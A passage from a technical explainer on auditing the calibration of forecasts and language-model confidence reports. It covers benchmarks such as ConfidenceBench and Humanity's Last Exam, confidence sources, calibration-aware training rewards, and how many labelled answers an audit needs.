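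The law and medicine example extends to a case where miscalibration is very hard to find. Suppose each question has 100 yes-or-no features, which are independent and equally likely to be present or absent. The model always gives its answer an 80% probability of being right. It is right 90% of the time when an even number of the features in some secret set are present, and 70% of the time otherwise. The model is perfectly calibrated on any group whose definition leaves out even one of the secret features.

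There are 2^100 possible secret sets, but by the same calculation as before, about 91,000 labelled cases contain enough information to identify the right one. The auditor still has to find it, which is the problem of learning parity with noise. Trying every set would take impractically long, and the running time of the best known algorithms still grows almost exponentially with the number of features. Once someone proposes the right set, an auditor can confirm the error with one pass through the data.

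Algorithms that produce multicalibrated forecasts must do the same search. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) first gives a method that goes through every group in the collection, then replaces that step with an agnostic learner. The second version is therefore efficient only when the collection can be learned efficiently.

Restricting which groups are checked keeps the search manageable. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 1.3 million groups that depend on at most three of them, such as "medical questions in Spanish that include a number", and an ordinary computer can check them all.

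## How are language models' confidence reports audited?

Most audits of language models avoid the computationally demanding checks over many outcomes and many groups. They only compare the model's confidence in each answer with whether that answer is right, so the calculation is easy. The hard parts are choosing the questions, getting a confidence number from the model and grading the answers.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks tended to be overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models can express calibrated confidence with suitable prompts, although *RAudit* (2026) notes that their calibration worsens when the kind of question changes. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 added evidence that models trained only to predict text give calibrated probabilities for the next word. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) observes that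 later stages of training reduce false statements but worsen calibration.

### An audit from start to finish

A small but complete audit comes from ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, who tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

1. **Choose questions with known answers.** One of the researchers wrote 200 four-choice questions and kept them private, so that no model could have seen them in training. A quarter of them are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The others test spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic and the recall of single words from well-known books.
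2. **Obtain an answer and a confidence.** The prompt asks for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100. Each model went through the questions three times.
3. **Grade the answers.** This is simple for multiple choice. If a model refuses to answer, the auditor records a random letter with a confidence of 25%.
4. **Group or smooth the results.** The researchers calculated the ECE with ten equal bins, and also a smoothed version.
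5. **Report the error with an interval.** They gave the average over the three runs and its standard deviation.

The standard deviation in step 5 measures only how much a model's answers vary from run to run. To estimate how much the result would change with 200 different questions of the same kind, an auditor can use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 200 questions from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the error each time. The middle 95% of these errors form an interval.

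The treatment of refusals also affects the outcome. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count each refusal as a random letter given with 25% confidence. A random letter is right 25% of the time, so every refusal adds a perfectly calibrated case to the record. They chose this rule because leaving refusals out would favour models that refuse the hardest questions.

The main measure is the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who guesses at random and always says 25% gets 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so doing worse than that does not by itself prove miscalibration. A model that is right half the time and always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. No calibrated model can score above 0.25, however, so Gemini 3.1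 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367, was miscalibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

### Three sources of confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the answer is a single letter, the auditor can use that letter's probability as the confidence. For longer answers, the auditor has to combine the probabilities of several tokens. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, so that long answers don't automatically get low scores. For two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 40%, the product is 36% and the geometric mean is 60%. Neither number necessarily equals the chance that the answer is correct. Many commercial services don't reveal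 token probabilities.

The auditor can instead ask the model to state a probability in words or digits, which works with any model. The model has learned to produce this answer as text, so it need not match the token probabilities.

The third source is agreement among repeated answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, draw 50 responses to each question and group those that mean the same, often using another language model. If 35 of the 50 responses name Paris, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%.

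These sources can give different confidence levels for the same model and question. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France outputs "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% of the time, a full sentence naming Paris 20% of the time, and something else 5% of the time. The text "Paris" has a probability of 40%, but 95% of the answers agree on Paris, and the model's stated confidence may well be 99%.

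Reasoning can instead make the token probability too high. Once a model has written out an argument that ends in an answer, the tokens of that answer are almost certain to follow. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured an ECE of 0.36 for such token probabilities on a test where the model was right 63% of the time, close to the 0.37 that a model certain of every answer would have had. The model might reach a different answer if it reasoned again from the beginning, and only the agreement measure would detect this.

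Kim and Kang isolated the effect of the prompt on token probabilities. They took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and kept each answer, its stated probability and its grade fixed, changing only the text placed before the answer when they read its token probabilities. The average token score was 15% when the answer followed the bare question and 73% when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it.

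In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change of prompt switched whether token probabilities or stated ones had the lower ECE. On average it moved the difference between their ECEs by 0.29, which is about the size of the difference itself. Changing the formula for the ECE moved the difference by less than 0.03 in this experiment, about a tenth as much, although bins can distort the ECE badly in constructed examples.

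A model's ECE can also be low partly because its overall confidence happens to be close to its accuracy. The higher token scores were usually better calibrated where a model was right more than half the time (in 8 of 10 combinations), but never where it was right less than half the time. Kim and Kang therefore recommend also reporting the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, which depends only on the order of the scores.

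### Results on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known public test that includes calibration is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from experts in many subjects. Each model is prompted for an answer and a confidence, and another language model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the reference answer. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports the root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, so large gaps count for more than they do in the ECE. The model from the first section, which stated 60%, 80% or 95%, has an ECE of 0.10 and a root-mean-square error of 0.12.

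The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale's results by model as of 1 May 2026. The last column of the table below gives the error that a model with the same accuracy would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 41% | 50 | 59 |
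| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8% | 79 | 92 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was almost as miscalibrated as a model that is certain of everything. Its calibration error is much lower than GLM 4.5's, but its higher accuracy is enough to explain the difference. Calibration can still vary widely at the same accuracy. By late 2026, Scale's leaderboard included a model with an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20, while the leader had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39. The leaderboard gives an interval for every accuracy figure but for none of the calibration errors, and it lists no calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

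The organisers considered a free-text question only if several leading models failed to answer it correctly, which makes models more likely to look overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 80% on 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. On those 200 questions alone, it states 80% and is never right. A newer model that tends to make the same mistakes will also look overconfident on those questions, even if its probabilities are accurate for ordinary questions.

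Errors in the reference answers have a similar effect, because a correct and confident answer then counts as a confident mistake. According to an earlier version of the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, an investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The test's organisers partly replicated this finding and now maintain a version that they keep correcting.

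A model's measured calibration can depend heavily on the questions it is asked. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of ConfidenceBench. On Humanity's Last Exam in February 2026, its accuracy was 34% and its calibration error was 46, and Scale Labs describes leading models' errors on that test as systematic overconfidence.

### Declining to answer

Some developers measure how often a model declines to answer, instead of asking it for probabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, uses a factual test called AA-Omniscience. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention scores 0. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57 points per question, about the same as its predecessor, Mythos 5, but it abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

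With these rules, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so a model gains by answering whenever p is above 50%. The test therefore measures how well the model separates questions on either side of that cutoff. It can't distinguish a model that is 55% sure of an answer from one that is 99% sure.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% right answers and a net score of 67 out of 100. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. When it didn't give a right answer, it gave a wrong one about 57% of the time, a share Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 has the lowest rate, 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes close with 8%. A model that declined every question would have a rate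 of zero, so the rate means little without the accuracy.

Most tests do not penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that this rewards guessing and makes models more overconfident. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

Calibration doesn't prevent such guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) constructs a model that memorises every fact it has seen. On other questions, it abstains at the correct rate and otherwise picks at random, with equal probability, from the possible answers. If asked for an unfamiliar person's birthday, it might give each date a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are calibrated, but nearly every date the model gives is wrong. A user could recognise the guess from its probability but not from the text, which may only name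 a date.

### Training for calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models of many sizes, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the models trained only to predict text, including small ones, were well calibrated by the agreement measure when they answered with a phrase or a sentence.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by how such training works. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on each of a certain set of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. The model could predict its training text better by making that answer a little less likely. If it can recognise those questions before it starts to write, training should already have made that change. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no improvement of this kind left. Their further claim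 that training finds the improvements that are easy to learn is a conjecture, supported by partial proofs and experiments.

The explanation also predicts that calibration should fail when a model can't anticipate its answer, which is usually the case when it works out a mathematics problem step by step. In the experiments, text-trained models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned first. On the easier problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it made up well below 100% of them.

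Later training on human preferences or rewards doesn't penalise a model for predicting badly, so it does nothing to preserve calibration. Many of the models trained this way were overconfident. Of three versions of a Mistral model, the one trained on preferences was less well calibrated than the original and the one trained further on example answers.

The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani and colleagues subtract the squared error of the stated confidence q:

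reward = outcome − (q − outcome)².

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward simplifies to p² − (q − p)². For any answer, this is highest when the model states q = p, which leaves p². Since p² is largest for the answer most likely to be right, the reward doesn't favor bad answers whose failure the model can predict. A logarithmic penalty can favor them. With honest probabilities, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by an answer that is certainly wrong.

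They tested this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters, using 20,000 questions from a modified version of a test called HotpotQA. Each question came with several paragraphs of text, but for some questions the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. They then tried the trained models on six other sets of questions:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other tests |
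|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond text prediction | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward with the confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With the usual reward, the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA equals the share of wrong answers, as it would for a model that always stated 100%. The new reward nearly eliminated the error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On unfamiliar questions, however, the error was seven times as large as on HotpotQA. *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same reward and also aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

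### Where these audits fall on the complexity map

Every audit that compares one confidence with one grade is a yes-or-no check in the sampling setting. A laptop could run the nearly linear method of Hu and colleagues on the 2,500 answers to Humanity's Last Exam in well under a second. Most of the computation goes into running the model. ConfidenceBench needed about 9,000 queries for its 15 models, and the agreement measure needs 50,000 responses for every 1,000 questions.

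A next-token distribution, by contrast, is a forecast over the model's entire vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 tokens. The exponential lower bound by Gopalan and colleagues would apply to testing whether the whole distribution is calibrated. Testing a distribution over complete responses would be even harder, because with that vocabulary there are 10^100 possible texts of 20 tokens.

Auditors avoid the problem by discarding most of the distribution. They group responses by meaning, which reduces the possible texts to a few distinct answers, and then keep only the most common answer, which reduces the forecast to a single yes-or-no event. This is enough for a user who wants to know whether to trust the answer, but not for a doctor who asks for the probabilities of 20 possible diagnoses and plans to act on several of them. For the doctor, the auditor would have to check each diagnosis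 separately, check the particular decisions the doctor faces, or use one of the more demanding tests that cover sets of outcomes.

### What an audit can certify

The most precise statement that such an audit can support has this form:

> With 95% confidence, the smooth calibration error of model version M's stated probabilities is at most 0.05 for questions drawn independently at random from collection Q, using prompt P, settings S and grading rule G.

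The tolerance here is 0.05, which also limits the lower distance from calibration to 0.10, by an inequality that Błasiok and colleagues proved. The 95% confidence level means that the auditor's method may produce a limit that is too low for at most 5% of the samples the auditor could draw, not that this particular model has a 95% probability of being calibrated. For the other two sources of confidence, the auditor would replace "stated probabilities" with a full description of how to calculate the number.

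The auditor must be able to draw questions from the collection Q. If a model answers all 2,500 questions of a test, the auditor knows the result for that list, apart from the randomness of the model's answers. An interval that accounts for the choice of questions makes sense only if the list represents a larger collection, and few benchmarks come with a description of that collection.

Calibration results for one subject may not hold for another. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using the same method had an ECE of 0.046 on trivia questions and 0.386 on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. If one in ten of a user's questions were of the second kind and the rest were trivia, the overall ECE could be as high as 0.9 × 0.046 + 0.1 × 0.386 = 0.08, about 1.7 times the ECE on trivia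 alone.

The direction of the error can also change between domains. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audits four models that recommended products from three catalogues. All four were underconfident on films and overconfident on toys, with mixed results on local businesses. The task was much harder for toys. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had a hallucination rate of 1% on films and 51% on toys. Lowering every probability would have improved calibration on toys but worsened it on films.

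The prompt P also affects stated probabilities, though perhaps less than it affects token probabilities. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average robustness score for stated confidence of 0.986 when researchers reword the request for an answer, and 0.913 when they reword the request for a confidence. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less stable. The spelling of an answer can also change the stated probability. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves and asked only for a probability, models gave the usual form of a correct answer 11 points more confidence than another accepted form, but gave a correct answer only 6 points more than a plausible wrong one. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) therefore measures calibration separately for each combination of model, question set and prompt, and also records how often a model gives a readable probability.

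A stricter grading rule G can make a model look more overconfident on the same answers. Kim and Kang first accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or the reference contained it, and then required an exact match. The stated probabilities, already too high under the lenient rule, stayed the same while accuracy fell by 11 points on average.

A certificate also applies only to the version M and settings S that the auditor tested. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a worse Brier score than Google's older 2.5 models on ConfidenceBench, so a newer version isn't necessarily better. Changing the settings can also change the score. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to standard improved its score from 0.141 to 0.117, and raising it to high gave 0.121.

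## How many labelled answers does an audit need?

Computing a language model's calibration error is quick, but grading its answers can be expensive, especially when an expert has to do it. With too few graded answers, even a perfectly calibrated model can look badly miscalibrated.

### Error that appears by chance

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 300 questions, each with a stated probability between 79% and 81%. An auditor sorts the answers by stated probability into 15 equal bins of 20. About 16 answers in each bin should be right, but chance moves that number up or down by an average of 1.4, which changes the bin's accuracy by 7 percentage points. The ECE averages the sizes of these gaps, whether they are up or down, so it comes out at about 0.07, although the true value is close to zero. With 3,000 answers, each bin holds 200 and the ECE falls to about 0.02.

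For n answers in B equally full bins, all with stated probabilities near p, the error that chance produces is roughly

0.8 × √(p(1 − p) × B/n).

Reducing it to 0.01 in this example takes about 15,000 labelled answers. Small benchmarks have far fewer. On ConfidenceBench's 200 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that spread its answers evenly over the ten bins would show an ECE of about 0.07.

A bootstrap interval doesn't reveal the problem, because resampling adds more random variation to what the sample already has. For the 300 answers, the resampled errors would typically range from about 0.07 to 0.13, a range that excludes the true value.

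### Error that bins hide

Using fewer, wider bins reduces the error due to chance but lets real errors cancel within a bin. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data the binned error never exceeds the true error. They also prove that for any set of bins, and any model whose stated probabilities vary continuously, some pattern of outcomes gives a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. After adjusting an image classifier's confidence, they measured its error on 25,000 labelled images. With 15 bins the error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins led them to conclude that it was at least twice as large.

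The best number of bins depends on the amount of data. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) simulates models with a known calibration error and finds that the number of bins that gives the least bias grows with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the best number from theory, both for bins of equal width and for bins with equal numbers of answers.

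A rough version of the calculation assumes that the gap between accuracy and stated probability, plotted against stated probability, has a slope of at most L. With B bins of equal width, the gap then varies by at most L/B within a bin, which limits how much error can cancel. Chance adds an error of about √(sB/n), where s is the variance of one outcome (0.16 for an event with an 80% chance). The two quantities are equal when B = (L²n/s)^(1/3), and each is then (Ls/n)^(1/3). With L = 1 and s = 0.16, this gives about 12 bins for 300 answers and 27 for 3,000. Because of the cube root, halving the error takes eight times as many labels.

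### Correcting the estimate

If the auditor averages squared gaps instead of absolute ones, they can correct exactly for chance. In a bin of 20 answers, chance raises the squared gap on average by the variance of the observed frequency f, which the auditor can estimate as f(1 − f)/19 and subtract. If 17 of 20 answers at 80% are right, the corrected squared gap is 0.0025 − 0.0067 = −0.0042. If 13 are right, it is 0.0225 − 0.0120 = 0.0105. For a calibrated model, the corrected squared gaps average zero. Kumar and colleagues took the correction from meteorology and proved that it makes the number of labels needed grow with √B instead of B, where B is the number of bins.

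The ECE has no such correction. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proves that no unbiased estimate of it exists, even in the simplest setting. If a model always outputs 80% and is right with probability q, the average value of any estimate based on n labels is a polynomial in q. A polynomial is smooth, so it cannot equal the true error |q − 0.8| for every q, because the true error has a sharp corner at q = 0.8.

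Their own method, V-ECE, is biased in the opposite direction. It uses part of the labelled data to predict where the model is overconfident or underconfident. On the rest of the data, it averages "outcome minus forecast" where it predicted underconfidence and "forecast minus outcome" where it predicted overconfidence. For the model that stated 60%, 80% or 95%, correct predictions give 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.10, the true ECE. A wrong prediction at 60% would give 0.05. Because the method makes its predictions without using the labels in the average, chance errors in those labels average out, and a wrong prediction can only lower the result. The average result over many samples therefore never exceeds the true ECE. On problems with a known calibration error, V-ECE was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for yes-or-no predictions.

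A lower limit on the ECE can only show that a model is miscalibrated. Certifying that it is calibrated takes an upper limit, which the data may not provide without further assumptions. Suppose a model spreads its stated probabilities over countless values near 80%. It may be right 80% of the time at every value, or always right at 80% of the values and always wrong at the others. The ECE is 0 in the first case and 0.32 in the second, but samples from the two look alike until a value repeats. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Lee and colleagues that no finite sample is enough to test the ECE without some assumption of smoothness.

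Rounding the forecasts or assuming a limit on the slope removes this obstacle. The auditor can also switch to the smooth calibration error, for which about 1/ε² labels are enough. Hu and colleagues prove that testing binned versions of the ECE takes at least about 1/ε^2.5 labels. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the binned versions need at least 100,000 labels, while 10,000 are enough for the smooth calibration error.

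### Are better models harder to audit?

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) adds the model's error rate r to the calculation. When errors are rare, outcomes vary little, because the variance of a single outcome, r(1 − r), is close to r. The error of the estimate is then about (Lr/n)^(1/3), and Wang argues that no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case.

Wang sums this up by saying that better models are harder to audit. But according to the formula, a given number of labels yields a more precise estimate as r falls. The number of labels grows only if the auditor also demands more precision from better models. With L = 1 and the constant set to 1:

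| Error rate, r | Labels for a precision of 0.02 | Labels for a precision of r/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 20,000 | 313 |
| 8% | 10,000 | 1,250 |
| 2% | 2,500 | 20,000 |

Wang is concerned with the last column, which is the right one for some uses. Suppose a company relies on a model for a million decisions, and the model states 99.9% every time. If it is right only 99% of the time, the ECE is just 0.009, but the company gets 10,000 mistakes instead of 1,000. An auditor who grades 100 answers would find no mistakes 90% of the time if the model is calibrated, and 37% of the time if its accuracy is 99%. Getting 300 right answers in a row shows, with 95% confidence, only that the accuracy is above 99%. Showing that it is above 99.9% takes about 3,000. The middle column is more relevant for someone who only wants to know whether "80%" means 80% or 70%, and for that purpose better models are easier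 to audit.

Wang applies the formula to MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, and reports that the test can't resolve calibration differences below 0.028 when L = 1.4 and r = 0.16. The formula gives (1.4 × 0.16/14,042)^(1/3) = 0.025, which also appears in Wang's detailed results. The formula leaves out a constant, so neither number is a literal margin of error. The slope limit, L, is also uncertain. For one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, Wang estimates it as 2.45 in one place and as 5, the highest value the method allows, in another.

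The experiments are also smaller than the abstract suggests. The abstract describes 27 combinations of six models and five benchmarks, but the results cover only 14 combinations and three models. In one combination, the model gets all 701 two-choice questions wrong, which suggests a fault in how its answers were read.

Wang's MMLU data show that real models can be much easier to audit than the worst case:

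| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 96% | 84.0% | 12.0 points | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 98% | 83.5% | 14.5 points | 0.143 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99% | 72.7% | 26.3 points | 0.262 |

These models are overconfident at almost every level, so nearly all the gaps have the same sign, and the ECE is the average confidence minus the accuracy. The auditor can estimate that difference without bins. Its standard error for the first model is about √(0.16 × 0.84/14,042) = 0.003, an eighth of the 0.025 from the formula. The worst case requires a model that keeps switching between slight overconfidence and slight underconfidence as its stated probability rises. In Wang's simulations, the error of the estimate approaches the cube-root rate as the number of switches increases.

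### Choosing which answers to grade

An auditor can have the model state its confidence on a large pool of ungraded questions, then choose which confidence levels to examine instead of grading answers at random. Wang argues that this improves the rate to √(r/n), whatever the slope. For r = 0.16, L = 1 and 10,000 labels, that would cut the error from about 0.025 to 0.004.

The proposed method uses half the labels to find out whether the model is over- or underconfident at each level, and the other half to measure the gaps where the direction is clear. Like V-ECE, it avoids the bias by settling the direction first. But Wang's proof relies on the levels with an unclear direction forming a narrow range, which doesn't follow from the slope limit. The limit keeps the gap from changing quickly but doesn't require it to change, so the gap could be too small to detect at every level. The faster rate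 is therefore plausible when the direction is clear at most levels, but Wang hasn't shown that it holds for every model.

The MMLU experiment doesn't test the difficult case. Its three models are the overconfident ones in the table above. With 2,000 labels chosen in this way, the error was between 0.008 and 0.009 for all three. For the first of them, a random sample of 2,000 labels estimates the difference between confidence and accuracy with a standard error of 0.008.

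Choosing which answers to grade helps more clearly when the model rarely states a given probability. If a model states 60% on 2% of questions, a random sample needs 5,000 labels to include 100 of those answers. An auditor who looks at the stated probabilities first can grade just those 100, then weight the result by 2% in the overall error.

### Auditing without true labels

Grading would cost nothing if an auditor could judge calibration from the model's own behaviour, for example from its internal activity or the consistency of its answers. In the worst case this is impossible. A slightly corrected version of Wang's proof takes two lines:

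1. Suppose a model states 80% on every question. If 80% of its answers are right, its ECE is 0, and if all of them are wrong, it is 0.8.
2. The questions, the answers and everything inside the model can be the same in both cases, so a method that sees only these gives the same estimate in both and is off by at least 0.4 in one of them.

(Wang's version assumes a gap of 100 points between accuracy and stated probability, which is possible only if the model states 0% or 100%.)

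Wang applies the result to any second AI system that judges the answers, however capable. But the proof assumes that the true answers could be different while the questions stay the same. That assumption is reasonable for the colour of a kiosk on a particular day, but not for arithmetic, where the question determines the answer. A judge that can solve an arithmetic problem is in effect supplying labels.

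A label-free method can therefore work if the auditor can justify assuming that the judge rarely misgrades answers. Each wrong grade among n answers changes the ECE by at most 1/n, so if the judge misgrades no more than 3% of the answers, the ECE computed from its grades is within 0.03 of the ECE under perfect grading. Checking the assumption takes few labels. If a person rechecks 300 randomly chosen grades and finds no mistakes, the judge's error rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence.

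An auditor could also assume that some weaker model is calibrated. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one model states 10% for half the cases and 70% for the other half, an average of 40%. A reference model known to be calibrated always gives 50%. The event must then happen half the time, so the first model's ECE is at least 0.10, which can be determined without checking any outcomes. The paper's method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction, which here turns 10% into 20% and 70% into 80%. If the two models don't contradict each other, the method makes no correction, even though both could be wrong.

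In the experiments, the reference was a version of the same model before its later training. On MMLU, the method lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.149 to 0.050 and that of LLaMA-3.1-8B from 0.261 to 0.143. The assumption that the reference is calibrated was only roughly true, and sometimes it failed. On the CommonsenseQA test, for example, the reference version of Ministral-3-8B had an ECE of 0.135.

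Kong and colleagues also measured how many labels it takes to show that the reference is the better calibrated of the two. In eight of nine combinations of model and test, it took between 48 and 197 labels on average. These numbers are small because the differences in ECE were large, up to 0.25. The ninth combination, Ministral on CommonsenseQA, took 750 labels because the ECEs were closer, at 0.135 and 0.169. Even 750 may be too low, since they drew the samples without replacement from only 1,221 questions, and samples that large overlap heavily.

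### Small groups

Suppose an auditor wants to check a model's calibration on questions in Spanish, which make up 5% of all cases. If the model states the same probability on all of them, about 4,600 labelled answers are enough to measure the gap between that probability and the model's accuracy to within two points with 95% confidence. A random sample would need about 92,000 cases, 20 times as many, to include that many in Spanish. But the auditor can see which questions are in Spanish before grading any answers, and so can pay for only 4,600 labels. If only an expert can tell which cases belong to the group, as with questions that rest on a subtly false premise, the auditor has to pay an expert to examine all 92,000.

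Wang overstates the cost of auditing several groups. With L = 1, r = 0.05 and a precision of 0.02, the formula gives 6,250 labels for one population, and 125,000 random cases for a group that makes up 5% of it. For ten such groups, Wang multiplies by ten to get 1.25 million, and concludes that the roughly 700,000 labelled medical images available are too few. But a single random sample of 125,000 contains about 6,250 cases from each group, so multiplying by ten counts the same labels ten times. An auditor who can select cases by group needs at most 62,500 labels.

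The bias due to chance returns when an auditor looks for the worst group. For *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) built simulated tasks, such as predicting whether a company will default on its debts, in which they know the exact probability for every case. They scored a perfect forecaster, which states exactly those probabilities. The score was the largest gap across ten bins and about 50 groups, with each gap weighted by its share of the cases. It was above zero at every sample size they tried, although it shrank as the samples grew.

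*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows that about (D + B)/ε² labels are enough to estimate the error to within ε for a whole class of groups, where D is the VC dimension of the class and B is the number of different probabilities the model states. With D = 100, B = 11 and ε = 0.05, that is about 44,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Computation can be a tighter limit here than the number of labelled answers. For each group, the auditor adds up the absolute gaps at the B stated probabilities, and the error is the largest total for any group in the class. To find the worst group with a learning algorithm, the auditor has to guess in advance whether each gap is positive or negative, which can take up to 2^B runs. With 11 stated probabilities, that is at most 2,048 runs, but with 101 it is about 10^30. Okoroafor proves that for some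 classes no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate this error closely, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Yet for the same classes, an efficient algorithm can produce a forecaster that is calibrated on every group to within a small error, so auditing is harder than forecasting here, unlike in Hazan and Kakade's theorem.

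## Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass the test?

A model can pass a calibration test even if it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model is right 70% of the time and always outputs a probability of 70%, it will pass, but its probabilities don't help a user decide which answers to double-check.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, reflects both calibration and this ability. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

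Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate them, the auditor groups the answers by stated probability. The calibration term is the average squared difference between each group's stated probability and its share of right answers. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's share of right answers and the overall share, f, so it is high when the model's probabilities separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), which here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, whatever probabilities the model states.

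Now suppose that the model answers 600 easy questions and 400 hard ones, and gets 540 of the easy ones and 160 of the hard ones right. It could report its confidence in several ways:

| Stated probability, easy / hard | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% / 40% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 100% / 50% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The model in the last row has an expected calibration error of 0.10 and would fail a strict audit, but it is more useful than the model that always outputs 70%. It is also easy to repair by replacing 100% with 90% and 50% with 40%. Replacing the constant model's 70% with another number would still leave it with no resolution.

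A calibration test misses this difference because it uses only forecasts and outcomes. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) describes tests that may also use the case itself. A model passes if every test in a chosen class gives nearly the same result on the real outcomes as on outcomes simulated from the model's own probabilities. The constant model fails a test that counts right answers to easy questions, because such answers make up 54% of the real cases but only 0.6 × 70% = 42% of the simulated ones.

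Calibration still has practical value. Foster and Hart describe an online retailer whose sales forecasts were miscalibrated, so its purchasing team had learned to order more than the forecasts indicated. After the retailer switched to a more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the team stopped ordering extra.

Failing a calibration test is also informative. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's results on political and economic pundits. Optimists gave a 65% probability to good developments that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bad ones that happened 12% of the time. A forecaster who cares only about passing the test can do much better than these pundits, who presumably believed their forecasts.

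### Passing on every sequence

Calibrating the constant model requires knowing its overall accuracy. In the sequential setting, a forecaster doesn't need even that, because the method Foster and Vohra published in 1998 corrects for past errors and becomes calibrated whatever the outcomes are.

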